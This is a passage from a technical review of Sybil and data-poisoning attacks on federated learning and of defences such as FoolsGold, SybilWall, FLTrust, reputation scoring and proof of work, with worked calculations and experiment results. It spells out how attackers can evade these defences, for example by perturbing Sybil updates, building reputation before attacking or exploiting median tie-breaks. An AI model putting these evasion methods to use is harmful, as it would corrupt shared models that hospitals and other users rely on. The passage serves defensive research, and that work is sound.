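In another test, Sybils sent poisoned updates only when their histories were dissimilar enough. To keep the Sybils' similarity down to 0.01, the attacker needed at least ten of them for every honest client that opposed the attack. Without a defence, the Sybils would only have needed to outnumber those clients. FoolsGold can therefore force even an attacker who knows how to evade it to use more Sybils, but these may be easy to create.

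### SybilWall: networks without a server

*Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2023) extends FoolsGold to networks in which each participant averages its model with its neighbours' models. In such a network, an attacker can prevent its Sybils from being compared with each other by connecting only one to each honest participant.

The SybilWall algorithm makes nodes share information about more distant nodes. In each round, a node sends every neighbour its own signed history and one other history from its records. It picks the other history at random, and each additional step a history has travelled makes it about 55% less likely to be chosen. The receiving node compares all the histories it holds, but averages only its own model and those of its direct neighbours. It always gives its own model the maximum weight.

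SybilWall's histories are sums of whole models, because a node can't verify which model its neighbour started from. Werthenbach and Pouwelse acknowledge that sums of updates would probably represent a node's behaviour better. They also assume that the attacker lacks the computing power to train a separate model for each Sybil, which makes the Sybils easier to match.

Werthenbach and Pouwelse tested SybilWall with 99 honest nodes and non-IID data. On Fashion-MNIST, with an average of four Sybil connections per honest node, most other defences failed, but SybilWall and FoolsGold were unaffected. With one connection per node, SybilWall stopped label flipping, but the backdoor's success rate rose slowly throughout training. They attribute this to the lack of honest data that would correct the backdoor. On MNIST, attackers generally did better with fewer connections, since extra Sybils gave SybilWall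 more matching models to detect. The network was fixed during training, so the experiments don't show how well SybilWall handles nodes that join later.

### Distance and similarity in four cases

The harm that a group of Sybils can do depends on both their distance from the consensus and their similarity. Suppose $s$ Sybils each lie at distance $R$ from the consensus, and the average cosine similarity between their deviations from it is $r$. The distance of their average from the consensus is then

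$$R\sqrt{\frac{1+(s-1)r}{s}},$$

which is close to $R\sqrt r$ for a large group with positive $r$. Whatever the Sybils do differently mostly cancels out, so only the shift they share affects the model.

The table applies this to four large groups of Sybils. Honest clients have a distance and variance of 1. The similarity of 0.36 is just below the level where FoolsGold starts to reduce a client's weight.

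| Sybils' submissions | Variance | Similarity | Shift of their average | Does distance catch them? | Does similarity catch them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical and far | 4 | 1 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Varied and far | 4 | 0.36 | 1.2 | Yes | No |
| Identical and near | 1 | 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| Varied and near | 1 | 0.36 | 0.6 | No | No |

Measuring distance from the consensus catches groups of fake clients that are far from it only if the consensus still reflects the honest clients. Attackers who submit separate random vectors, as in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, differ from one another and are far from the consensus. The malicious workers in the 2019 experiments were identical to one another and close to the consensus, as were the label-flipping clones that Multi-Krum kept in the average when each honest client held examples of only one digit.

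Sybils whose updates differ from one another are a practical problem for similarity scores. Tertulino and colleagues found in 2026 that FoolsGold stopped Sybils with similar updates but not those with perturbed updates. *FLAegis* (2025) cites studies in which cosine similarity failed to separate malicious from benign clients, particularly when attackers imitated the direction of benign updates.

Sybils whose models vary but stay close to the consensus escape detection because each one looks like an ordinary client with its own peculiarities. They shift the average 40% less than the same number of identical Sybils at the same distance, but the attacker can compensate by adding more of them. If the server weights all clients equally, 12 identical Sybils among 39 honest clients move the average by about 0.24 times the honest distance, and about 26 varied Sybils would have the same effect.

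Honest clients with overlapping data have related deviations, so the server has to tolerate similarities much higher than chance would produce. If honest clients' deviations were unrelated, a similarity of 0.36 would be easy to spot, because chance similarities in a model with a million independent parameters would typically be around 0.001.

Histories can expose some of these Sybils. Suppose each one repeats the shared shift every round but varies the rest of its update at random. The random part grows more slowly than the shared part when the server adds up the deviations, and similarity after $T$ rounds is

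$$\frac{0.36}{0.36+0.64/T}.$$

By the third round this is 0.63, which is enough for exclusion under FoolsGold's thresholds. The method fails if each Sybil keeps the same individual variation in every round, because that variation then grows as fast as the shared shift. It also can't help with a newcomer's first submission.

### Combining the two signals

A server can exclude a client if either signal flags it, which would catch every group in the table except the group that is both varied and near. Fung and colleagues tested such a combination by adding Multi-Krum, set to expect one attacker, to FoolsGold. Five Sybils attacked while a separate client submitted a model aimed directly at the poisoning goal. Each defence failed on its own, but together they stopped both attacks.

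Excluding every client flagged by either signal also excludes more honest clients. If the distance test wrongly flagged 10% of honest clients and the similarity test wrongly flagged 5%, independently of each other, the server would exclude 14.5% of them. Requiring both flags would reduce false exclusions to 0.5%, but the server would then catch only Sybils whose models are both identical to each other and far from the consensus.

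Werthenbach and Pouwelse found a similar trade-off when they added distance-based rules to SybilWall. On a dataset of house-number photographs, a median, a weighted median and a Krum filter all made attacks less successful, but plain SybilWall had the highest accuracy overall.

Honest clients with similar data are most at risk from the similarity score. FoolsGold's rescaling gives every client full weight if all are equally similar, but if two hospitals in the same city have a similarity of 0.9 and the rest of the federation is diverse, both get zero weight. Pardoning doesn't help because the two are equally suspicious, so their patients' data no longer contributes to the model. Several hospitals that treat the same rare disease could trigger both signals, since they would be far from the consensus and close to one another.

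Another approach uses different tests for different kinds of attacker. *FLAegis* describes MAB-RFL, which looks for Sybils in a graph of cosine similarities and uses clustering to find attackers that aren't Sybils.

The server can also treat similar clients as fewer clients instead of excluding them. Under the covariance-based weights described earlier, a group of $s$ clients with equal variances and pairwise similarity $r$ counts as

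$$\frac{s}{1+(s-1)r}$$

independent clients. The two city hospitals would together count as about 1.05 clients instead of none. Sybils with a similarity of 0.36 would never count as more than 2.8 clients, however many identities they used. They could gain more votes by becoming less similar, but only by giving up more of their shared shift.

To use these weights, the server would need a consensus that the Sybils hadn't already moved, and a reliable estimate of how similar each client is to every other. This similarity is hard to estimate even without coordinated attackers, as Nguyen and colleagues' mixed results with five honest clients showed.

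## Fake clients in the majority

Defences that trust the consensus to reflect the honest clients usually assume that honest clients outnumber malicious ones. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a backdoor defence, still relies on this assumption and describes it as standard. The assumption is much less safe where an attacker can register accounts freely. *FedGuard* (2025) cites an estimate that more than 90% of registered accounts in certain mobile operating systems may already be compromised, although the figure comes from a single 2019 study.

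### Three, four and five Sybils

Four honest clients again submit 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 for a model with one parameter, but this time several Sybils all submit 3.0. The server scores every client as before. It measures the distance of each submission from the median of all submissions and sets the client's credibility to $1/(\text{squared distance}+0.01)$.

| Sybils | Share of clients | Median | Share of credibility | Weighted mean | Plain mean |
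|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43% | 1.1 | 0.4% | 1.04 | 1.86 |
| 4 | 50% | 2.05 | 55% | 2.10 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 56% | 3.0 | 99.8% | 3.00 | 2.11 |

With three Sybils, the median is still an honest value, and scoring removes almost all of their influence. With five, the median is the Sybils' own value, so the honest clients become the outliers. Each Sybil has a credibility of 100 and each honest client about 0.25, which leaves the honest clients with 0.2% of the total weight, compared with 44% in a plain average. Adding the two Sybils moves the weighted mean from 1.04 to 3.00, but the plain mean only from 1.86 to 2.11.

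With four Sybils, the median is 2.05, halfway between 1.1 and 3.0. The Sybils get slightly more than half of the weight because they all submit the same value, while three of the honest clients are further from the median than the Sybils are. If the server rescored every client around the new average, as truth discovery does, the result would move further towards 3.0. Some software returns the lower of the two middle values instead of their average. That would protect the server here, but the attacker could submit −1.0 instead of 3.0.

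The harm can also outlast the round, because a server that keeps credibility scores would record the honest clients as unreliable and the Sybils as reliable, and use those records in later rounds.

A different formula wouldn't solve the problem because, as with the limit on breakdown points, the genuine group can't be identified from the numbers alone. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2025) states that no robust rule can reliably tell the two groups apart if it uses only the submissions from a round with a malicious majority.

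The server therefore needs information from outside the round. If it measured distance from a previous global model of 1.0, the five Sybils would move the weighted mean only to 1.008, which would prevent a sudden takeover. But Sybils that submitted 1.1 would get 45% of the weight and move the mean to 1.05. That would be the reference for the next round, so the Sybils could still take over gradually.

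### A majority by chance

Sybils can also form a majority in a single round when they are a minority overall, because the server usually selects clients at random. In the second set of RobustFed tests described earlier, the server drew ten clients per round from a pool of 100, of which 30 were malicious. If every client was equally likely to be drawn, the probability that at least six of the ten were malicious was

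$$\sum_{k=6}^{10}\frac{\binom{30}{k}\binom{70}{10-k}}{\binom{100}{10}}\approx 0.039.$$

There was a further 10% chance of a tie. The expected number of malicious majorities over 100 rounds is about four, and the probability of at least one is 98%. Larger samples are far safer. If a tenth of 30,000 phones are Sybils and a server picks 300, the probability of a Sybil majority is below one in $10^{60}$.

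Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning: Impact of Client Subsampling and Local Updates*, work out how large the sample has to be. If a share $x$ of all clients is malicious, the honest clients keep their majority throughout $T$ rounds with probability at least $p$ when the server samples at least

$$\left\lceil\frac{\ln\big(4T/(1-p)\big)}{D(x)}\right\rceil+2 \text{ clients},\qquad D(x)=\frac12\ln\frac{1}{4x(1-x)}.$$

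As $x$ approaches one half, $D(x)$ approaches zero and the required sample grows without limit. For 500 rounds and a probability of 99%, the formula gives these sizes:

| Malicious share of all clients | Clients to sample per round |
|---|---|
| 10% | 26 |
| 20% | 57 |
| 30% | 143 |
| 40% | 601 |

If the formula gives more clients than exist, the server has to use them all. The formula gives a conservative estimate. In an experiment with 150 clients, 30 of them malicious, Allouah and colleagues found that training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients, about half the number in the table.

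These calculations assume that every registered client is equally likely to take part. Phones are often offline, but an attacker can keep every Sybil available all the time. If 70 honest clients are each available a quarter of the time and 30 Sybils are always available, Sybils make up 30% of registered clients but about 63% of those the server can choose from.

Two groups have proposed ways to survive an occasional round in which most participants are fake. Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, limit the damage one round can do. In most rounds, clients send only the change in their gradient since the previous round, and the server shortens any change that is large compared with how far the shared model has just moved. Occasionally, the server asks a larger group for full gradients. They prove that training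 still converges even if some rounds have no honest participants.

Otsuka and colleagues instead have the server store a running average of each client's gradients and apply the robust rule to all clients, using stored values for those it didn't select. Attackers who are a majority of the selected clients are then still a minority of the inputs. In image-classification tests with 20% of clients malicious and 10% selected per round, this method was the most accurate of those compared. But the analysis assumes a fixed set of clients, and the server has no stored gradients for a new client.

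Both methods still require an honest majority among all registered clients, so an attacker who can register without limit can defeat them by adding more Sybils. Malinovsky and colleagues say that without such a majority, the problem is impossible to solve in general.

### Experiments with hospital records

Tertulino and colleagues tested what happens as the Sybils' share grows past one half. They trained a small neural network on MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified hospital records, to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. The network's inputs came from seven variables, including age, type of insurance and number of diagnoses. The 546,028 admissions all came from one hospital system, and the researchers deliberately divided them unevenly among ten simulated hospitals. In one version, the share of admissions that ended in death ranged from 0.11% at one hospital to 10.5% at another.

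Because only 2.16% of admissions ended in death, a model could be 98% accurate by predicting that everyone would survive. The researchers therefore measured AUC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means the model tends to assign higher risks to patients who survived than to those who died.

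The ten hospitals took part in all 50 training rounds, and 2, 5, 10 or 15 Sybils joined at round 10, making up 17%, 33%, 50% or 60% of the participants. Unlike the attackers in the tests of credibility scores described earlier, these Sybils were true newcomers. Each declared a dataset size equal to the honest clients' average. For the two rules compared with the median, the trimmed mean and Krum, the researchers supplied the true number of Sybils, capped at the largest number each rule allows. A real server wouldn't have this advantage.

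In the first attack, every Sybil submitted the same vector of random numbers. The table shows the AUC at round 50. "Held" means the AUC stayed near its level without an attack, about 0.87 for plain averaging and 0.89 for the median.

| Defence | 5 Sybils (33%) | 10 Sybils (50%) | 15 Sybils (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.568 | Failed | Failed |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.892 | 0.500 | Failed |
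| Trimmed mean | Held | Below 0.5 | Failed |
| Krum | Held | Below 0.5 | Failed |
| Norm clipping | Held | 0.880 | 0.435 |
| FoolsGold | 0.888 | 0.888 | 0.888 |
| Identity gate | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.873 |
| Identity gate, then median | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.893 |

Two Sybils were enough to lower plain averaging's score to 0.826. The median, trimmed mean and Krum worked well against a minority of Sybils but failed once Sybils made up half of the clients, as the theory predicts. FoolsGold gave the identical Sybils no weight from the first round of the attack. The identity gate, which admits only hospitals with a credential from a trusted issuer, rejected every Sybil before the server evaluated its submission.

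Norm clipping shortens any update longer than the round's median length. With ten honest clients and ten Sybils, the software used the lower of the two middle lengths, which belonged to an honest hospital. With 15 Sybils, the median length was a Sybil's, and the defence failed. The same tie-break wouldn't protect the coordinate-wise median. A random vector lies below the honest values in about half of the parameters, and in those parameters the lower middle value is the Sybils'. This may be why the median produced a model that gave every patient the same score and so had an AUC of exactly 0.500.

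### Perturbed and label-flipping Sybils

In the second attack, each Sybil added its own random noise to the shared vector. The parameter $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise relative to that vector, and the expected cosine similarity between two Sybils is $1/(1+\sigma^2)$. These are the results with ten Sybils:

| Noise $\sigma$ | Similarity between Sybils | Median | Krum | FoolsGold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
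| 0 | 1 | 0.500 | Below 0.5 | 0.888 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.500 | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.500 | 0.896 | 0.893 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.792 | 0.897 | Failed |

Each of the three rules failed or lost accuracy at some noise level, and at every level at least one of them did. An attacker who knows which rule the server uses can choose a noise level at which it performs poorly.

Noise helps the median because it scatters the Sybils. If the honest values are close to zero, all ten Sybils lie on the same side of them only when the shared value outweighs every Sybil's noise. At $\sigma=1$, the shared value has to be the highest or lowest of 11 equally variable numbers, which has a probability of 2/11, or 18%. The probability is about 65% at $\sigma=0.3$ and 100% without noise. In parameters where the Sybils fall on both sides, the median stays near the honest values.

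Krum recovers at much lower noise levels because it selects submissions that are close together. The model has 4,225 parameters, so two Sybils with $\sigma=0.1$ have an expected squared distance of $2\times0.1^2\times4225\approx85$, which is evidently more than the squared distance between similar hospitals. Noise well below 0.1 would probably have made Krum fail again.

FoolsGold failed even against a minority of Sybils. With five of them and $\sigma=1$, its AUC fell to 0.464. FoolsGold penalised the honest hospitals because they were learning the same task and so resembled one another more than the Sybils did. The Sybils held about a third of the weight at round 10 and all of it by round 26.

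Random vectors are easy to recognise because they are much larger than honest updates, so in the third attack each Sybil imitated a hospital. It trained the current shared model on 5,000 records taken from an honest client, with the death and survival labels swapped.

| Defence | 5 Sybils (33%) | 10 Sybils (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.741 | 0.250 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.883 | 0.186 |
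| Trimmed mean | 0.879 | 0.191 |
| Krum | 0.889 | 0.113 |
| Norm clipping | 0.737 | 0.202 |
| FoolsGold | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Identity gate | 0.872 | 0.873 |

When half the clients were Sybils, all three robust rules did worse than plain averaging, as credibility scoring did in the one-parameter example. Krum scored 0.113, close to 1 minus the 0.889 it scored against five Sybils, so its model ranked patients backwards about as well as an honest model ranks them correctly. Norm clipping gave no protection because the Sybils' updates were the same size as honest ones. FoolsGold succeeded because Sybils that start from the same model and train towards the same reversed goal produce similar updates. It never gave the Sybils more than 4% of the total weight.

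The largest effects are clear, but the small differences aren't reliable. Tertulino and colleagues ran each label-flipping test only three times, and the results for plain averaging against five Sybils had a standard deviation of 0.156. They also didn't test attacks designed against a specific aggregation rule, and such attacks can defeat robust rules even when attackers are a minority.

None of these defences is variance-based credibility scoring, but several are similar. The median is often used as the consensus, Krum scores clients by their distance from their neighbours, and norm clipping measures distance from the previous global model. A variance score around the median would presumably fail at the same share of Sybils as the median, since the Sybils would then be at or near the reference. A score based on distance from the previous global model could reject the random vectors whatever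 the share of Sybils, provided that the server set its threshold before they arrived. It would be much worse at rejecting label flippers, because their updates looked normal in size.

### A reference that clients can't outvote

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, respond to a malicious majority by taking the reference away from the clients. The server collects a small clean dataset, which they call the root dataset, and in each round trains the current shared model on it, as a client would. This produces a server update $u_0$. The trust score of client $k$ is the cosine similarity between its update $u_k$ and the server's, with negative values set to zero:

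$$\tau_k=\max\{0,\cos(u_k,u_0)\}.$$

The server then rescales every client's update to the length of its own and takes the weighted average:

$$u=\frac{\sum_k \tau_k\,\dfrac{\lVert u_0\rVert}{\lVert u_k\rVert}\,u_k}{\sum_k \tau_k}.$$

All updates with a positive weight have the same length as $u_0$ and point less than 90 degrees away from it, so their average can't be longer than $u_0$ or point in the opposite direction, however many Sybils there are. The server can also score newcomers on their first submission, because it doesn't need their history or a comparison with other clients.

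Cao and colleagues prove that the final model stays within a bounded distance of the best one for any number of malicious clients. The proof assumes that the root dataset comes from the same distribution as the clients' data, and that the loss has a single minimum and curves upwards everywhere, which isn't true of neural networks. The bound grows roughly with $\sqrt{d/|D_0|}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $|D_0|$ is the size of the root dataset. With a million parameters and 100 examples, this factor is 100, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

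In the main FLTrust experiments, the root dataset had 100 examples. With non-IID data on MNIST and up to 90% malicious clients, the researchers report error rates close to those of FedAvg without an attack. The median and trimmed mean had error rates above 85% when 40% of clients were malicious. The researchers also designed an attack specifically against FLTrust and tested it on six datasets. Under this attack, FLTrust matched attack-free FedAvg up to a limit of between 40% and just over 60% malicious clients, depending on the dataset. *FedGuard* puts the limit for methods that use a clean validation dataset at around 60%.

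One reason for a limit is that small trust scores add up. If ten honest clients each have a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the server's update and 90 Sybils each have 0.1, the Sybils get 64% of the weight. They can then turn the training well away from the honest clients' direction, though they can't reverse it.

### What clean data costs

The root dataset has to resemble the clients' data. Cao and colleagues tested this by increasing the share of the root dataset that came from a single class. In an unbiased dataset, each of the ten classes makes up 10%. The table gives error rates without any attack and under the attack designed for FLTrust, with 20% of clients malicious.

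| Root data from one class | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, attack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 6% | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 6% | 8% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 8% | 13% | 21% | 68% |
| 80% | 11% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Moderate bias in the root dataset did little harm on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, a root dataset with 80% of its images from one class left the model guessing even without an attack, because the server gave weight only to updates that resembled its own distorted one. An attacker who can add examples to the root dataset might have the same effect, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may not withstand this.

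A keyboard company can build a root dataset by asking employees to type sample sentences, and anyone can pay people to label a hundred digits, but medical records are harder to get. Tertulino and colleagues object that the server would have to hold representative clinical data, which hospitals form a federation to avoid. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) suggests keeping the server's clean data to about 1–4% of the total, because a server with much more could train a good model without clients. In one of the MNIST tests, though, a model trained on only the 100 root examples had an error rate of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust, so the clients' data still helped.

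A small root dataset is also likely to omit rare cases. In the earlier example, a new hospital treats patients with a lung disease that the other nine never see. Suppose that the server's data contain no such patients either, that the server and the nine hospitals all compute the update $(1,1,1,0)$, and that the new hospital submits $(1,1,1,4)$. The new hospital's trust score is 0.40. After rescaling and weighting, its update moves the rare-disease parameter by 0.07, compared with 0.4 under plain averaging. Later in training, when the other updates have shrunk to $(0.1,0.1,0.1,0)$ and the new hospital submits $(0.1,0.1,0.1,4)$, its update moves the parameter by less than 0.001. FLTrust doesn't exclude the hospital, but if the rest of the model converges quickly, training will have almost stopped before the model learns to handle the hospital's rare-disease patients correctly.

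## Starting credibility and the cost of a new identity

When a server excludes a Sybil, the attacker can register another account. The attacker therefore loses influence only if new accounts start with little weight or are hard to get. Either condition also makes it harder for honest newcomers to contribute.

### How much weight a newcomer gets

Fed-Credit starts every client at a credibility of 1. This caused no harm in its tests, where all ten clients began together. But after each round it also subtracts the lowest credibility from every client's, which can leave established clients with very little. If four established clients had 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0, as in the earlier example, a newcomer starting at 1 would have 94% of the total credibility. A server that admitted clients during training would have to rescale the scores first.

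Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A Credibility-aware Swarm-Federated Deep Learning Framework in Internet of Vehicles*, use a neutral start. Groups of nearby vehicles each train a joint model, and a roadside unit compares its loss on test data with that of the global model. The unit counts the times the group's model did better, $p$, and the times it did worse, $q$, and sets the credibility to

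$$\frac{p}{p+q}.$$

Both counts start at 1, a Beta(1,1) prior that treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A new group's credibility starts at 0.5, rises to 0.67 after one good result and reaches 0.9 after eight. Wang and colleagues also give more weight to groups with more vehicles, which an attacker could exploit by adding fake ones.

A more cautious server puts newcomers on probation and gives each a small weight $e$ until it has built up a record. This limits what one newcomer can do, but small weights add up. If $H$ established clients have weight 1 and $S$ Sybils have weight $e$, the total is $H+Se$, and the Sybils' joint share is

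$$\frac{Se}{H+Se}.$$

They reach half of the total when $Se = H$, which takes $H/e$ identities. With 100 established clients, the numbers are:

| Starting weight | Share of one newcomer | Share of 100 newcomers | Newcomers needed for half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99% | 50% | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.50% | 33% | 200 |
| 0.1 | 0.10% | 9.1% | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.99% | 10,000 |

With a starting weight of 0.01, a takeover requires a hundred times as many identities, but they still cost nothing if accounts are free. An attacker with a narrower aim also needs fewer identities. Controlling a class that makes up a tenth of the honest data, as in the earlier label-flipping calculation, would take about a fifth of the established clients' total weight, or 2,000 identities.

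The server could instead cap the combined weight of all newcomers at, say, 5% of the total. Adding more Sybils would then take no more weight from the established clients, but it would leave less for honest newcomers. If ten honest clients joined alongside 10,000 Sybils and all had equal weight, the honest ones would share about 0.005% of the total. The cap also stops limiting Sybils once they finish probation, because each then has the same weight as any established client.

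### Coming back under a new name

Suppose a server starts newcomers at a credibility of 0.5 and cuts a client's credibility to 0.2 after suspicious behaviour. An attacker who can register freely will abandon the account and return with a new one at 0.5, which is known as whitewashing. No penalty can therefore keep such an attacker's credibility below the starting value for long. To keep known offenders at a low credibility, the server has to start all newcomers equally low.

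Friedman and Resnick (2001) analysed the problem for online communities in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. In their model, randomly paired strangers repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if both cooperate. Players can change their names freely. Cooperation can survive if newcomers accept poor treatment until they have a record, because a cheat who returns under a new name has to accept that treatment again. Friedman and Resnick show that no other stable arrangement produces substantially more cooperation, so some loss to honest newcomers is unavoidable as long as players can change names freely. Their proposed remedies include entry fees and identifiers that an authority issues only once to each person.

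Excluding Sybils is more effective if accounts cost money, because the attacker has to keep buying new ones. Suppose that 100 Sybils with a starting weight of 0.5 join 100 established clients with a weight of 1, and that an account costs $1. If the server never excludes the Sybils, the attacker holds a third of the weight for $100. If it excludes them after every round, holding that share for 50 rounds costs $5,000.

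Not every Sybil benefits from re-entry. If the server scores submissions before averaging them, a model far from the consensus gets no weight, whichever identity submits it. Re-entry helps when the server averages before scoring, as Fed-Credit does, or when it needs several rounds to detect an attack. In an earlier example, the server detected Sybils with varied updates in the third round because their accumulated histories had become too similar. They could avoid detection by leaving after the second round and returning under new identities.

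### Earning credibility before attacking

An attacker can also keep its accounts and behave well until the server trusts them. Later bad results then lower their credibility less. Under the $p/(p+q)$ rule, a client with 98 good results and no bad ones has a credibility of 0.99, and ten bad results in a row lower it only to 0.90, whereas the same ten results would take a newcomer from 0.5 to 0.08.

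Building such a record may take little effort. If the server measures distance from the previous global model, a Sybil can get a variance of zero without training by returning the model unchanged. Tertulino and colleagues object to behaviour scores partly for this reason. New honest institutions start without a reputation, and a patient attacker can build one before attacking.

Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven (2025), in *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation*, combine a client's current distance with its history. Their method, HRA, measures how far each model lies from the geometric median and converts the distance into a factor $\phi$. In the standard configuration, $\phi$ is 1 up to a distance of 3, then falls in a straight line to 0 at a distance of 7. The server updates the client's reputation $r$ by

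$$r \leftarrow \rho\, r+(1-\rho)\,\phi,$$

where $\rho$ determines how long the past counts, and weights the client's model by $r\phi$. Sheikhi and colleagues don't specify a starting reputation. If it were zero and $\rho$ were 0.9, a client that always stayed within a distance of 3 would have a reputation of 0.65 after ten rounds and 0.9 after 22.

A perfect reputation doesn't help an attacker that suddenly submits a distant model, because $\phi$ immediately reduces its weight to zero. But an attacker that stays within a distance of 3 keeps its full weight and its reputation. Reputation makes a difference only at distances between these two cases. At a distance of 5, where $\phi$ is 0.5, a trusted attacker's weight starts at half of the normal weight and gradually drops to a quarter as its reputation declines.

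In the main HRA experiment, ten clients trained a model to recognise attacks in 5G network traffic. With 70% of the clients malicious, HRA reached 98.7% accuracy, compared with 84.8% when it used only the current distance and 78.5% when it used only reputation. The geometric median is not guaranteed to withstand a malicious majority, so HRA probably succeeded because the attackers' models were scattered. Sheikhi and colleagues call all their comparisons with other defences statistically significant, but six of the nine p-values they list are above 0.05.

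The experiment also provides little evidence about new Sybils, because the same ten clients took part throughout and those labelled as Sybils only added large perturbations to their models. Sheikhi and colleagues acknowledge that a strategic attacker could behave well at first and then attack selectively.

FLARE, the system by Younesi and colleagues, starts every client with a reputation of 0.5. The server considers whether a client's update resembles its own past updates, how unusual it is among the current round's updates, how regularly the client takes part, and how much its response times vary. Reputation rises by 0.05 after a benign round and falls by 0.15 after a suspicious one. By default, the server excludes clients whose reputation is below 0.25. Two suspicious rounds are therefore enough to exclude a newcomer, while excluding a client with a perfect reputation takes six.

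An attacker could misbehave in one round out of four indefinitely, because three good rounds restore the reputation it loses in a bad one. Younesi and colleagues tested attackers that misbehaved in 30% of rounds, which is slightly too often to keep their reputation. With a fifth of the clients attacking this way, FLARE reached 87.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 80.2% without reputation decay. Against the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, whose models stay close to honest ones, FLARE reached only 29.3%, compared with 17.9% without decay.

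Younesi and colleagues assume that clients can't forge identities, and they didn't test clients that joined during training. Their published pseudo-code would be risky if attackers could register freely, because it also raises the reputation of clients that the server didn't select. An account that submits nothing could raise its reputation from 0.5 to 1 in ten rounds. The server recalculates the reputation when it selects the account, but a high reputation makes selection more likely.

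### Making every submission costly

Mosqueda González, Hasan and Brunie, in *Mitigation of Sybil-based Poisoning Attacks in Permissionless Decentralized Learning*, charge clients in computing time. Their 2025 protocol, SyDeLP, is for networks that anyone can join. Every submission must include a proof of work, which shows that the sender has solved a time-consuming puzzle. As Douceur's analysis implies, a single puzzle at registration wouldn't be enough, because an attacker could register one identity after another with the same computer. SyDeLP therefore requires a new proof from every identity in every round:

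1. Each participant looks up the shared model and the difficulty of its own puzzle on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly.
2. It trains the model, signs the result and solves the puzzle.
3. Verifiers discard submissions with late or invalid proofs.
4. A filter such as Multi-Krum removes suspicious models, and the verifiers average the rest.
5. Participants whose models pass the filter gain a point, which makes their next puzzle easier. The others lose a point, but can't go below zero.

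The puzzle is a verifiable delay function, a calculation that takes a set number of consecutive steps but is quick to check. Attackers can't speed up one puzzle by dividing it among several machines, though they can run a separate puzzle on each. The input includes the participant's public key, so Sybils can't share a solution, and a code derived from the latest block of the ledger, so they can't prepare one before the round begins.

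A participant with $\Phi$ points faces the initial difficulty $D$ multiplied by

$$f(\Phi)=\left(\frac{T-\alpha}{T-1}\right)^{\Phi},$$

where $T$ is the number of rounds and $\alpha\ge 1$ sets the size of the discount. At $\alpha=1$ there is no discount.

The discount rewards honest participants, but a patient attacker can earn it too. To see how much it can gain, write $s=(\alpha-1)/(T-1)$, so that $f(\Phi)=(1-s)^\Phi$. Suppose that the attacker can solve $P$ full-difficulty puzzles per round. In the worst case that Mosqueda González and colleagues analyse, it begins with $P$ Sybils, all of which submit honest models and earn points. In the second round these Sybils cost only $(1-s)P$, which leaves enough capacity for $sP$ new ones. The attacker's whole capacity is then in use again, and the next discount frees another $sP$. After $T$ rounds it has

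$$P+(T-1)sP=\alpha P$$

Sybils. If the filter can withstand $\beta$ malicious participants, the network is safe as long as $\alpha P\le\beta$.

The attacker can't do better by leaving some Sybils idle while it builds up others. Each unit of work on a Sybil reduces the work that Sybil next requires by $s$ units. The work of $T-1$ rounds can therefore reduce the combined work the Sybils require by at most $(T-1)sP$, and the attacker has to cover the remainder with its capacity of $P$ in the final round.

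A larger discount saves honest participants work but lowers the computing power that the network can withstand. For 100 rounds and $\beta=40$, the formula gives these figures:

| $\alpha$ | Highest safe attacker capacity (puzzles per round) | Final difficulty for a participant that always passes | Its total work, compared with no discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 20 | 37% | 63% |
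| 4 | 10 | 5% | 31% |

Even without a discount, an attacker could exceed the limit by renting 41 machines that can each solve one puzzle per round. Proof of work therefore protects a large network better than a small one, because $\beta$ can increase with the number of honest participants.

A participant that changes its key loses its points, so an attacker that has earned easier puzzles gives them up when it re-enters under a new key. An attacker without points loses nothing by changing its key, but it still has to solve a full-difficulty puzzle for every submission. Its influence in a round therefore depends on how many puzzles it can solve, not on how many keys it has used.

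Mosqueda González and colleagues tested SyDeLP by having 100 participants, 33 of them malicious, train a spam filter on text messages for 100 rounds. They used Multi-Krum with $\beta=40$ and compared SyDeLP with SybilWall and MAB-RFL. The attackers flipped labels, reversed their updates or sent random vectors. The attackers all submitted the same model in one set of tests and differing models in another.

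SyDeLP stayed close to attack-free performance under a wider range of attacks than the other two defences. But none of the three withstood attackers that flipped labels and submitted different models. The spam filter's F1 score, which combines the share of spam it caught with the share of flagged messages that were spam, fell almost to zero. Mosqueda González and colleagues suggest that similarity measures may not detect label flipping when there are only two classes.

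The researchers fixed the number of malicious participants at 33, below Multi-Krum's limit of 40, so the results mainly show how well Multi-Krum filters models. The researchers leave the worst-case attack and the blockchain implementation to future work. The case for the discount formula therefore rests on the proof, which assumes that the filter catches every poisoned model when at most $\beta$ participants are malicious. The label-flipping result shows that this assumption can fail.

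### Checking who is behind an identity

The identity gate that Tertulino and colleagues tested relies on an authority that vouches for each client, which Douceur identified as the way to rule out Sybil attacks. It suits hospitals because public bodies already license them. The gate works as follows:

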